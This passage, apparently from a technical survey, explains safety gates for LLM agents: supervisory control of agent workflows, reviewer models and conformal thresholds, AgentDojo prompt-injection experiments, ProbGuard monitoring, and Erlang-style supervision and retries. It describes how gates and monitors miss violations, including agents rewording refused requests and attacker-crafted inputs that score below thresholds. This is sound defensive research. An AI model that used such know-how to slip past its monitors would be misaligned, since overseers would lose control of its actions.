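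Step 3 then removes both "approved" states, because the agent can never use the approval and so cannot finish the run. The supervisor cannot prevent a person from approving, so the removals continue back through the review to the starting state. Gu and Zhu's full model of this process has 30 reachable states. If the results of tests and reviews count as uncontrollable, only the six end states remain, and no supervisor can be safe and still let every run finish.

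The remedy is to change the deployment process. In the second version, a completed rollout goes to a staging area, and a separate `publish` action makes it live.

```
approved --start--> rolling out ==finish==> staged   --publish--> LIVE
   ||                   ||                    ||
incident,           incident,             incident,
  thaw                thaw                  thaw
   ||                   ||                    ||
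approved            rolling out ==finish==> staged   --publish--> FORBIDDEN
(frozen)            (frozen)                (frozen)
                        |
                        +-----abort-------> ABORTED
```

Now the system can enter the forbidden state only through an action that the supervisor can block. If an incident occurs during the rollout, the release waits in the staging area until the freeze ends. In the full model, which now has 32 reachable states, the computation removes only the two forbidden ones. The airline could protect its refunds the same way. `pay_refund` would create a pending payment, and a second action would release the money, so the gate could still stop the payment if a fraud alert arrived between the two actions.

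The result depends on which events the engineer lists as uncontrollable. Gu and Zhu also ran the first version with the optimistic assumption that the supervisor could refuse `finish`, and the result then showed that the agent could deploy safely. The computation cannot detect a mistake in the list, because the list is one of its inputs.

The method also has to enumerate every reachable state. Ramadge and Wonham warn that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components, and Gu and Zhu's model can grow in the same way as marks carry more kinds of data. An engineer can enumerate the states before deployment, after which the gate only looks up the current state in a table. The gate must have the current state to do this. *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that supervisory control is computationally intractable in general when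 the supervisor observes the system imperfectly.

### When the agent tries again

In classical supervisory control, an event that the supervisor disables does not happen. After a refusal, however, a language model can propose the same thing again or something else, and each attempt requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu show that the supervisor that refuses as little as possible in each state can therefore cause more refusals over a whole run than a stricter one.

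In one example, an agent can finish its task directly or go through an intermediate state called the room. In the room, it can either take the exit, which finishes the task, or propose a forbidden action. The room is safe because the supervisor can refuse the forbidden action there. The most permissive safe supervisor therefore lets the agent in, while a stricter one refuses entry.

Suppose the agent proposes to enter the room with probability *a* and otherwise takes the direct route. Once inside, it proposes the forbidden action with probability *b* and otherwise takes the exit. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average. The expected number of calls to the model is therefore:

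- **Permissive supervisor:** 1 + *a*/(1 − *b*). The supervisor always admits the first proposal, and with probability *a* the agent then needs 1/(1 − *b*) further calls to leave the room.
- **Stricter supervisor:** 1/(1 − *a*), because the agent repeats its first choice until it takes the direct route.

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.99, the permissive supervisor needs 51 calls on average and the stricter one needs 2. The stricter supervisor needs fewer calls on average whenever *b* is greater than *a*, and the difference grows without limit as *b* approaches 1. An agent might behave this way if an injected instruction to take the forbidden action stays in its context. With the same probabilities and a limit of ten calls, the agent fails to finish its task about 46% of the time under the permissive supervisor and 0.1% of the time under the stricter one.

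Gu and Zhu give a method for finding the safe supervisor with the lowest expected cost, given an estimate of how likely the agent is to propose each action in each state. The method starts from the most permissive safe supervisor and modifies it to refuse a safe action if admitting that action would lead to a higher expected cost than refusing it and having the agent try again.

This refinement only removes permissions, so a bad estimate cannot make the supervisor unsafe, though it can cause the system to make more calls than necessary. Suppose the true values of *a* and *b* are 0.99 and 0.01, but the engineer estimates them as 0.5 and 0.99. The method then selects the stricter supervisor, which needs 100 calls on average where the permissive one would need 2.

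The release agent is a more realistic case. It must run both the tests and the security scan, in either order. In Gu and Zhu's illustration, when neither check has run, the agent proposes each with probability 0.425 and otherwise makes a useless proposal. If only the scan has run, it proposes the tests with probability 0.85. But if only the tests have run, it proposes a premature deployment with probability *h* and the scan with probability 1 − *h*.

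The supervisor can avoid the state in which the premature requests occur by refusing to run the tests before the scan. That costs some refusals at the beginning, when the agent proposes the tests first. The stricter order is worthwhile if

1/(1 − *h*) − 1/0.85 > 1/0.425.

The left side is the expected number of attempts at the second check when the tests run first, minus the expected number when the scan runs first. The right side is the expected number of attempts the agent needs to propose the scan when neither check has run. The inequality holds when *h* is greater than 43/60, or about 72%. At *h* = 0.9, premature requests add about 4.4 refusals to an average run if either order is allowed, but 1.2 if the scan must come first. At *h* = 0.98, the figures are 24.4 and 1.2. If the agent makes premature requests equally often after either check, fixing the order doesn't help.

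The threshold of 43/60 applies only to this invented agent. The calculation also assumes the agent's probabilities stay the same after a refusal, but a real model may change its approach, repeat itself or give up. Later experiments measure how agents recover from refusals.

Gu and Zhu further assume that the agent does not know which actions the supervisor currently permits. This assumption may conflict with good design, since an error message that lists the permitted next steps could save an honest agent many attempts. The same message would also let an attacker learn at once what they could otherwise learn only one refusal at a time. Neither assumption affects safety, which holds for any sequence of proposals.

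### From the model to the running system

All these proofs are about a model of the system. Gu and Zhu state four assumptions under which safety in the model implies safety in the running system, and describe how the system can reach an unsafe state if any one of them fails.

| Assumption | How the system becomes unsafe without it |
|---|---|
| The model's starting state matches the real one | The model starts with an approval that no person gave |
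| Each real step changes the system as the model records | The interface mistakes a command to delete the production database for one to delete the staging database |
| Every unsafe situation is a forbidden state in the model | The list of forbidden states leaves out credential leaks |
| Every consequential action and outside event goes through the gate | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a shell, or an incident freezes releases but nothing reports it to the gate |

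The proof follows the real system and the model step by step. They start in matching states, and each action or event moves both to matching states. The supervisor keeps the model out of its forbidden states. Since every unsafe situation in the real system corresponds to a forbidden state in the model, the real system stays safe.

The second assumption depends largely on the interface that translates the model's text into an action, which Gu and Zhu consider the part most prone to error in practice. The assumption also requires the gate to process proposals and events one at a time, and an admitted action to take effect before any outside event can intervene. This timing matters for the two-step rollout because `publish` is a safeguard only if it takes effect at once. If publishing took a minute, an incident during that minute would recreate the original problem.

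The fourth assumption is Anderson's requirement of complete mediation, extended to outside events. Sandboxes and restricted credentials can force the agent's actions through the gate, but they cannot ensure that outside events, such as incidents, are reported to it. The source of each such event must send the gate an authenticated report, or the gate can query the source for a freeze before it admits a release. Gu and Zhu's gate stops admitting actions and alerts a person if it receives an event that the model does not allow for in the current state, but it cannot respond this way to an event that never reaches it.

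Even if all four assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only which actions occur, in what order and how often. A deployment may have passed its tests and have a valid approval, yet contain a backdoor. An email may be permitted at that point in the workflow but go to a recipient the attacker chose, or include a password. Detecting these problems depends on the validator, which Gu and Zhu do not analyse, and on any tests and human reviews in the workflow. An attacker can also persuade a person to approve something malicious, and the gate will then accept the approval like any other.

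## Theory: how far a fallible reviewer can be trusted

Gu and Zhu do not analyse the validator, which in practice is often a reviewer model, a language model or classifier that judges another model's proposals. Because the reviewer will sometimes be wrong, a gate that depends on it can offer only statistical guarantees about how often errors occur. These guarantees hold only if future proposals resemble the ones used to measure the reviewer.

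### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

Most reviewers give each proposal a risk score, and the gate blocks any that score at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. Plotting the two error rates against each other for every threshold gives the ROC curve.

One of Ray's simulations uses an artificial reviewer whose scores follow two normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. Permitted actions score 0 on average and violations score 2.5. The table gives four points on the reviewer's curve.

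| Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.025% | 84% |

Ray uses a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to identify the best curve that any gate can achieve with given information. Each possible score has a ratio of how often violations receive it to how often permitted actions do. A gate that refuses the scores with the highest ratios first refuses the fewest permitted actions for a given share of violations caught. If it admits one of those scores, it has to replace the lost catches by refusing scores with lower ratios, so it refuses more permitted actions for the same number of catches. An operator can wrap the reviewer in code that rescales its scores, applies two thresholds or settles borderline cases at random. Each wrapper is another rule for turning the same scores into decisions, so it cannot beat the best curve.

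Only new information can lower that curve, and a reviewer may fail to use it. Ray tested this with tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents with banking, Slack, travel and office tools encounter prompt injections. Ray built 123 pairs with identical tool calls and text. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which has no authority to give instructions. A reviewer shown only the call had to guess which version was unauthorised. When the prompt also included the source, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorised version as riskier 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 56.1%, and a half-billion-parameter model scored 50%, the same as guessing.

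### Errors over a whole run

An agent makes many proposals, so even a small miss rate adds up. Let *q* be the share of proposals that violate the policy, *b* the reviewer's miss rate and *H* the number of steps in a run. A step lets a violation through if the proposal is a violation and the reviewer misses it, which happens with probability *q·b*. If the steps are independent, all *H* of them are harmless with probability (1 − *q·b*)^*H*. The probability that at least one violation gets through is therefore:

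R = 1 − (1 − *q·b*)^*H*

Suppose 1% of proposals are violations, the reviewer misses 5% of them, and a run has 200 steps. Then *q·b* is 0.0005, and R = 1 − 0.9995^200, or about 9.5%. Reducing R to 1% would require a miss rate of about 0.5%, at which the simulated reviewer would refuse 53% of permitted actions. R also depends on how often the agent proposes violations. If 10% of its proposals were violations and the reviewer still missed 5% of them, R would be 63%.

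The formula assumes that violations and misses are independent across steps. Real errors tend to cluster, because a reviewer that misunderstands a task may misjudge every call in it. As an extreme case, suppose the reviewer misses every violation in 5% of runs and none in the rest. Its overall miss rate is still 5%, but R falls to 4.3%, and the average bad run contains 2.3 missed violations instead of about one. As long as *q* and *b* are the correct average rates, R cannot exceed *H·q·b*, here 10%, whatever the pattern of errors.

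False blocks add up too. A reviewer that wrongly refuses 3% of permitted actions will do so about six times in a 200-step run, and more than 99% of runs will have at least one false block. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a monitor that limits false alarms over the whole run. At each step, it computes how much more likely the scores so far are in runs that end in failure than in runs that end in success. If both distributions were known exactly, raising an alarm when this ratio passed 20 would flag at most 5% of successful runs, whatever their length. In practice, engineers have to estimate the distributions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that choosing the threshold from a calibration sample weakens the guarantee, which then holds for most samples but not all. The method does not guarantee that failing runs will be caught.

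### Adding more reviewers

Adding a second reviewer and refusing a call if either one flags it reduces misses only if the second reviewer catches violations that the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 5% of violations independently, both miss the same one 0.25% of the time, and R in the 200-step example falls from 9.5% to 0.5%. Ray gives bounds that hold for any correlation. Two reviewers that each miss 5% and falsely block 3% will together miss between 0% and 5% and falsely block between 3% and 6%.

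Language-model judges seem to share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items asking whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes, which for this panel is 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

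Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Neither study tested judges on tool calls, so the figures may differ for a gate. Using better or more varied models may not solve the problem. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more between models from the same developer, but also between models that are individually more accurate.

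### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal calibration lets an operator choose a threshold for a target miss rate, with a guarantee that holds for small samples and makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The operator has the reviewer score *n* known violations and sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)·τ rounded down and τ is the target miss rate. With 99 violations and a target of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

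This works if the next violation comes from the same source as the 99, because it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if it scores below the threshold, which puts it in one of the five lowest places, so the probability of a miss is at most 5%. The assumption that every ordering of the old and new violations is equally likely is called exchangeability, and it is weaker than independence.

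*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from misses to any bounded loss that never rises as the rule becomes stricter. They proved that the expected loss on the next case stays at or below the target. They also showed that if a stricter rule can sometimes increase the loss, the procedure's expected loss can exceed the target by any amount, up to the maximum possible loss.

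The guarantee holds on average over the calibration samples an operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold that misses more violations than the target allows. With 19 independent violations and a target of 5%, the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores, and there is about a 14% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10%. Larger samples reduce this variation. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate a system that outlines gut polyps, with a target of missing 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

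Stricter targets require more labelled violations and make the gate refuse more permitted actions. If (*n* + 1)·τ is less than 1, there is no position to choose and the gate must refuse everything. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 labelled violations. To keep the risk over a whole run below 5%, Ray divides the target by the number of steps. For 200 steps, the miss rate per violation must be at most 0.025%, so the gate needs at least 3,999 labelled violations before it can admit anything. Even with unlimited labels, the simulated reviewer would refuse 84% of permitted actions at that miss rate.

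The division is so demanding because it allows for a run in which every proposal is a violation. If an operator could be sure that at most 1% of proposals at each step were violations, a miss rate of 2.5% would be enough, and 39 labelled violations could support it. But few operators could rely on such a limit, because prompt injection can raise the share of violations. Labels may also be correlated and so provide less evidence than their number suggests. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which calibrates separate thresholds for different kinds of field in a tool call, warns of this for similar fields from the same run.

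Calibrating on whole runs avoids the factor of 200. For each labelled run, the operator records the lowest score of any violation in it. The gate lets a violation through in that run if the threshold is above this score. The ranking argument then applies to runs instead of individual calls, so 19 runs are enough for a 5% target. But someone has to find every violation in each run, and the runs must be exchangeable with future ones. Neither form of calibration on benign data carries over to adversarial inputs, because attackers can write violations that score lower than those in the sample.

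*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a related method, conformal decision theory, which controls risk over the long run without assumptions about the distribution. A long-run guarantee still permits violations in the short run, so it suits small, recoverable losses better than large payments.

Ray's test on AgentDojo shows how serious the drawbacks of calibration can be with real reviewers. Twenty-three models, from small open ones to commercial systems such as Claude Opus 4.5, rated 132 instructions for risk from 0 to 100. The 97 permitted items were user tasks, and the 35 violations were the goals of prompt injections. Ray used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well each model separated the two groups. The AUC is the probability that a random violation scores higher than a random permitted item, with ties counting as half. The models' AUCs ranged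 from 0.66 to 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the simulated reviewer. Larger models did not consistently do better.

Ray then repeatedly split the items in half, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. Each half had only 17 or 18 violations, so at a 5% target all 23 models had to refuse everything. At 10%, Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, missed 1% of violations but refused 78% of permitted items. The items were instructions without the surrounding conversation, and an instruction that is harmful only because an attacker planted it may look ordinary on its own. Some of the errors may therefore be due to missing context rather than poor judgement.

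### When a refusal changes what comes next

The analysis so far treats the proposals as fixed, but an agent reads the refusal and proposes something else. If it submits 20 wordings of a forbidden request, and the reviewer has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, at least one gets through 64% of the time.

Ray proves with a two-step example that no amount of offline data can settle how a gate will perform in these conditions. Two agents, A and B, behave identically when there is no gate. The first proposal is a violation with probability 10%, and the second is always permitted. The reviewer gives every proposal the same score, so its error curve is the same for both agents. They differ only after a refusal. If the gate refuses the first proposal, A's second is still permitted, but B's is a violation with probability 50%. (The percentages are illustrative, and the proof works for any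 values strictly between 0 and 1.)

Suppose the gate must never let a violation through. It cannot tell good proposals from bad, so it has to refuse the first one from either agent, which is a false block 90% of the time. It can then admit A's second proposal but has to refuse B's, so it averages 0.9 false blocks per run with A and 1.4 with B. Logs recorded without the gate are the same for both agents, as are the reviewer's scores, so the operator cannot tell from them which average to expect and has to run the agent with the gate in place to find out.

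An operator who knows how the agent responds to refusals can build that knowledge into the gate. In another of Ray's models, the agent's second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the refused first proposal scored high, and 2% of the time if it scored low. The second proposal has the same score in both cases, so only a gate that stores the first score can distinguish them. For a 5% risk per run, the best gate with this memory makes 0.55 false blocks on average, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one with a single fixed threshold.

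Ray also tested live gates on AgentDojo, with 949 episodes in each condition, paired by user task and injected goal. The agent was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024. The gates scored each tool call before execution, using either the same model or its 3-billion-parameter version.

| Gate | Calls refused | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% (45 of 949) | 25.4% |
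| 7B reviewer, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 3.2% (30 of 949) | 24.3% |
| 3B reviewer, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 0.4% (4 of 949) | 18.0% |

The 3B gate clearly reduced attacks, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent proposed. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The smaller drop in attacks under the 7B gate could be due to chance. The two gates differed in threshold as well as model, so the results do not show that the smaller model is the better reviewer.

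Offline scores predicted these results poorly. On the Slack items, the 3B model had an AUC of 0.44, worse than guessing, while Gemma 2 9B had 0.84. But in live Slack episodes, the 3B gate cut successful attacks from 25 to 3 out of 105, while Gemma had no clear effect at the three high thresholds Ray tried. The offline Slack set had only five violations, so its AUC values are imprecise. The thresholds also affected the live results, since the 3B gate refused 60% of Slack calls and Gemma refused at most 3%.

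In a rerun of 389 of the episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the 7B gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to refusals that sent the agent down a different path. Some may be due to variation between runs, because the number of attacks that succeeded without a gate also changed, from 45 in the first test to 38 in the rerun. If refusals do cause new violations, a stricter gate can increase the loss in some runs, and calibration on whole runs then no longer meets the condition that Angelopoulos and colleagues require.

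### Predicting harm from past runs

A monitor can also try to predict how a run will go. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as Pro2Guard, learns a simplified model of the agent's behaviour from past runs. One of its examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on.

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe.
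2. ProbGuard counts how often past runs moved from each state to each other state. In the example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 steps from the state "in the kitchen, stove off", so the estimated probability is 17%. The standard method also adds one to the count of every possible move, so that a move missing from the data does not get a probability of zero.
3. During a new run, ProbGuard computes the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state from its current one. If this falls below a threshold, it intervenes.

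Such a model is called a Markov chain because the probability of each move depends only on the current state. An intervention can stop the run or add a warning to the agent's prompt. A warning is weaker than a gate's refusal because the agent can still continue.

Wang and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on simulated household tasks. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter.

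| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe outcomes but also most of the useful work. Warnings did better on both measures than stopping at a threshold of 0.5, which suggests that this agent often changed its plan when told about a risk.

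Wang and colleagues also applied ProbGuard to a driving simulator whose software does not use language models. ProbGuard warned of every violation in the seven scenarios they report, up to 38.7 seconds ahead. The longest warning came at a threshold of 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead.

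ProbGuard formally guarantees that, given enough past runs, its estimate of the probability of staying safe has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.1 of the true value. This takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs for household tasks, depending on the task. For driving, a weaker version of the guarantee takes 185 to 1,016 runs. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task or scenario, so their experiments show how the monitor performed without the guarantee. An error of 0.1 can also matter, since an estimate of 0.95 would pass a threshold of 0.9 even if the true probability were 0.85.

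Even with enough runs, the guarantee assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant to what the agent does next. If an agent has just read an injected instruction and the facts don't include this, ProbGuard gives the same forecast as if the agent had not read it. ProbGuard learns the chain before deployment and does not update it, so the estimates can become wrong if the agent gets a new model or tool, or because the warnings themselves change the agent's behaviour.

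## Engineering practice: supervision trees and restarts

An agent system needs a way to handle the unfinished task when a monitor such as ProbGuard stops a run or an agent's process crashes. Engineers at Ericsson developed one such method, the supervision tree, for telephone switches, and several agent frameworks now copy it. The tree controls when processes start and stop, but not what they produce.

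### Workers, supervisors and crashes

In *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, Armstrong (2003) describes the method he and his colleagues built into the programming language Erlang and its OTP libraries. He assumes that large programs always contain errors when they go into service. An Erlang program therefore consists of many isolated processes that interact only by exchanging messages, so a fault in one does not damage the data of another. Worker processes carry out the program's tasks, while supervisor processes only monitor workers or other supervisors and hold instructions for starting, stopping and restarting them.

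A worker should stop at once when it meets a case it can't handle. This policy is known as "let it crash". In one of Armstrong's examples, a program turns `load` into code 1 and `store` into code 2, but the specification doesn't mention `jump`. If the programmer invented a code for it, later steps would run on a wrong value. Armstrong leaves the case out, so a process that receives `jump` fails immediately with an error that names the instruction. Any process linked to the failed one receives an exit message. The message has the same form when a whole computer fails, so the same recovery code can handle hardware and software faults.

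The supervisor usually begins by restarting the worker from a known state. If that does not help, Armstrong advises trying a simpler task, and then a simpler one still, until the system is only protecting itself from damage.

A supervisor also needs a rule for the failed worker's siblings. Erlang/OTP's *OTP Design Principles* gives three main strategies.

| Strategy | What the supervisor restarts | When it fits |
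|---|---|---|
| `one_for_one` | Only the failed child | The children are independent |
| `one_for_all` | All the children | They share state that the failure may have corrupted |
| `rest_for_one` | The failed child and those started after it | Later children depend on earlier ones |

The last of these depends on order. According to Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour*, a supervisor starts its children in the order listed and stops them in reverse.

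Every supervisor also has a limit on how many restarts it can make within a set number of seconds. When failures exceed the limit, the supervisor stops its children and then itself. The failure then escalates to the supervisor's parent, which applies its own restart strategy and limit.

### A failure climbs the tree

The airline's service might have two levels of supervisors above its workers.

```
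airline service       (at most 1 restart in 10 minutes)
├── session store
└── refund desk       (rest_for_one, at most 3 restarts in 60 seconds)
    ├── booking connection
    └── agent
```

Suppose the booking system starts sending dates in a new format. The booking connection cannot read the traveller's record and crashes a few seconds after each lookup.

1. The connection crashes. The refund desk restarts it, along with the agent, which started later and depends on it. The agent looks up the booking again and the connection crashes again.
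2. The fourth crash within 60 seconds exceeds the desk's limit. The desk stops the agent and then itself.
3. The airline service restarts the refund desk, whose count begins again at zero. The connection crashes four more times, and the desk stops again.
4. The desk has now failed twice in ten minutes, which exceeds the airline service's limit of one restart. The airline service stops the session store and itself. No supervisor remains above it, so something outside the tree has to alert an operator.

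By this time the connection has crashed eight times, because the restart limits multiply. The desk allows four crashes each time it runs, and the airline service starts the desk twice. Another level with a limit of three restarts would raise the total to 32. One unreadable record has shut down the service for every customer. A better design would return the parsing failure to the agent as an ordinary error and reserve crashes for faults that a restart might fix.

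A per-minute limit on restarts can also be too lenient. An agent that works for half a minute before each crash never fails four times in 60 seconds, so the desk would restart it forever and pay for new model calls each time. Agents often work this slowly. A cap on attempts per task would stop the loop.

*Wactorz* (2026), a system that runs agents whose code a language model wrote, keeps restarting an agent that crashes repeatedly, but lengthens the delay between restarts to minutes and eventually to an hour. It never stops retrying after crashes because outages usually end, and an agent that had stopped for good would stay down until someone noticed. Code that fails to compile would fail every time, so the system reports it to the user instead of restarting it.

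When code keeps failing at run time, Wactorz also sends it back to the model with the error report and saves the repaired version. This can fix faults that a restart cannot. But if the repair removes the error by changing what the agent does, that change will persist through every later restart.

### What agent frameworks put in the tree

In Sagents, a library for Elixir (a language that runs on Erlang's platform), each conversation has its own supervision tree. Sagents' *Architecture Overview* describes a process that runs the agent, a supervisor for any sub-agents, and a parent over both. The agent's files belong to a separate process outside this tree, so several conversations can share them.

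If the agent process crashes, its supervisor restarts it, but the conversation is lost unless the application has saved it. The documentation's example saves it every 30 seconds. The saved state contains the messages, the to-do list and some data from add-on components. The application rebuilds model settings, prompts and tools from code instead of saving them, so an operator can correct a faulty prompt and then resume the same conversation.

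Many failures never reach the supervisor. When the model provider returns an error, Sagents reports it and keeps the conversation intact. When a tool fails, the error goes back to the model, which can retry or ask the user. The supervision tree therefore mainly handles faults in the harness.

ADK for Elixir, another agent framework, handles restarts differently. Its *OTP Supervision Tree* describes a top supervisor that uses `rest_for_one` because sessions depend on a registry and a store that start before them. But supervisors do not restart individual sessions after a crash. The code that runs agents creates a new session when it needs one. A session can save its state as it shuts down, but a sudden power cut would prevent this.

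The last child in ADK's tree is a circuit breaker, a component that stops calls to a service that keeps failing. In the example configuration, the breaker opens after five consecutive failed calls to a model provider. Further calls fail immediately for the next 60 seconds, and then the breaker tests whether the provider has recovered. Without a breaker, an outage could leave every agent waiting on calls that are bound to fail. The breaker starts last, so if it crashes, nothing else restarts. It covers only calls to the model, so an airline would need another one for its payment service. It also can't stop a wrong refund that the model proposes while the connection is working.

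Terraphim, a Rust library, lists the same three restart strategies and saved state. The claims about Sagents, ADK and Terraphim are based on the projects' own design documents, which describe intended behaviour and give no measurements of how often a restarted agent finishes its task.

### Wrong answers that crash nothing

An OTP supervisor reacts when a process exits, so it does not react to an agent that tells the traveller a refund is on its way without calling `pay_refund`, or one that pays a refund the policy forbids, because both keep running normally. Armstrong told programmers to raise an exception wherever the specification gives no instruction, and complained that many guess instead. A language model in the same position usually guesses too, and its guess often looks like a good answer.

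Armstrong's method can handle this, but only with extra work. He defined an error as any deviation from the behaviour the specification requires, and recommended turning requirements into assertions that the program checks as it runs. For example, a function that must finish within a given time should raise an exception if it does not. An agent needs such assertions in code outside the model. The airline could compare every reply that promises a refund with the payment ledger, and end the run with an error if no payment matches. A gate that blocks the same call ten times doesn't cause a crash either, so the harness has to count the refusals and report a failure when there are too many.

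A check can also pass its findings to the agent instead of the supervisor. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites a monitor that adds a note to a tool's result, naming the property the result violates and the tools available for recovery. On ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tools fail openly or silently, the monitor raised the success rate from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

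Restarts also give an imperfect check more chances to miss an error, just as rewording a refused request does. If the agent always gets a certain task wrong and the check catches 70% of wrong answers, independently each time, a wrong answer gets through 30% of the time with one attempt and about 76% of the time with up to three restarts. A restart limit that suits crashes may therefore be too high for failed checks.

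### Effects that outlive the process

One of Armstrong's example servers keeps its old state if a request causes an exception, so each request either succeeds completely or leaves the data inside the process unchanged. This doesn't undo actions outside the process. If the request had already told a bank to send $420, going back to the old state would erase the server's record of the payment without recovering the money.

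An agent that saves its conversation every 30 seconds can easily repeat a payment after a restart. Suppose it pays the refund ten seconds after a save, and the process crashes five seconds later. The restored conversation ends before the payment, so the agent is likely to propose it again. In the eight-crash example, an agent that paid before each lookup could send the refund eight times.

More frequent checkpoints narrow this gap. Pan's *Your Agent Needs a Supervisor, Not a Retry Loop* describes systems such as Temporal that keep a journal of completed steps. After a crash, these systems return the recorded results of those steps and rerun only the interrupted step. A crash can still occur after the bank has paid but before the harness has written the journal entry.

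To cover that case, the call has to be idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The harness attaches a key to the payment, and the payment service returns the original result if it receives the same key again. The harness should derive the key from the task, for instance from the booking and the clerk's approval. A key computed from the model's arguments would be unreliable because, as Yagubyan found, arguments often differ between runs of the same task. A key based on the booking alone would block a legitimate second refund.

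The same precaution applies after a timeout. Woo and colleagues point out that an operation that times out may still have taken effect, and they cite research in which blind retries duplicated writes.

Idempotent calls don't help when an early step succeeds and a later one fails permanently. If the agent cancels the reservation and `pay_refund` then fails, the traveller has neither a seat nor the money. The harness needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets a completed one. In this case, it would rebook the traveller on the flight. If several steps have succeeded, their compensating actions normally run in reverse order.

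Compensation may be incomplete, because someone else may have bought the seat in the meantime and a sent email can't be unsent. Designers can reduce the damage by putting the hardest steps to reverse last. Ordinary code should carry out the compensations, since the agent has just failed. Compensations also need the same gates and keys as any other external effect. A supervision tree provides none of this, because its instructions cover how to restart a process, not what the process has done.

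### When another try fails the same way

Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks. If each attempt fails independently, three attempts all fail 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If the agent always fails the same tasks, the failure rate stays at 30% after any number of retries. In an intermediate case, 20% of tasks always fail, and each attempt at the other 80% has a one-in-eight chance of failing. The failure rate on the first attempt is again 30%, but after three attempts it is still about 20%.

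Armstrong made a similar point when he announced his thesis. Replication protects against hardware faults, but not against a software fault that every copy shares.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, compares published results for three coding agents with what independent attempts would produce.

| Agent | Success on first attempt | Success after retries | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
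| Verdent | 76.1% | 81.2% after 3 attempts in the same context | 98.6% |
| USEagent | 33.2% | 49.5% after 5 fresh attempts | 86.7% |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 44.1% after 5 fresh attempts | 79.0% |

Yang attributes Verdent's shortfall to failed attempts that stay in the context and mislead the next one. Assuming eight steps per task, he calculates that an earlier failure raises the error rate at each step from 3.4% to 23.9%. But he treats every task as equally hard and fits one result by adjusting one unknown number, so the close fit is no evidence that the explanation is right. His theorem that clearing the context always helps also assumes that a failed attempt makes the next one worse.

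USEagent and OpenHands started each attempt afresh and still fell far short of the prediction. Yang attributes their shortfall to some tasks being harder than others, which could also explain Verdent's. With two more attempts in the same context, Verdent solved about 21% of the tasks it had failed, while USEagent and OpenHands each solved about 24% of theirs with four more fresh attempts. The agents differ too much for a fair comparison, but these figures give no clear sign that keeping the old context did harm.

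### Old errors and fresh contexts

Controlled experiments can hold the task constant and change only the context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in that test, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

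To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, a set share of which were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

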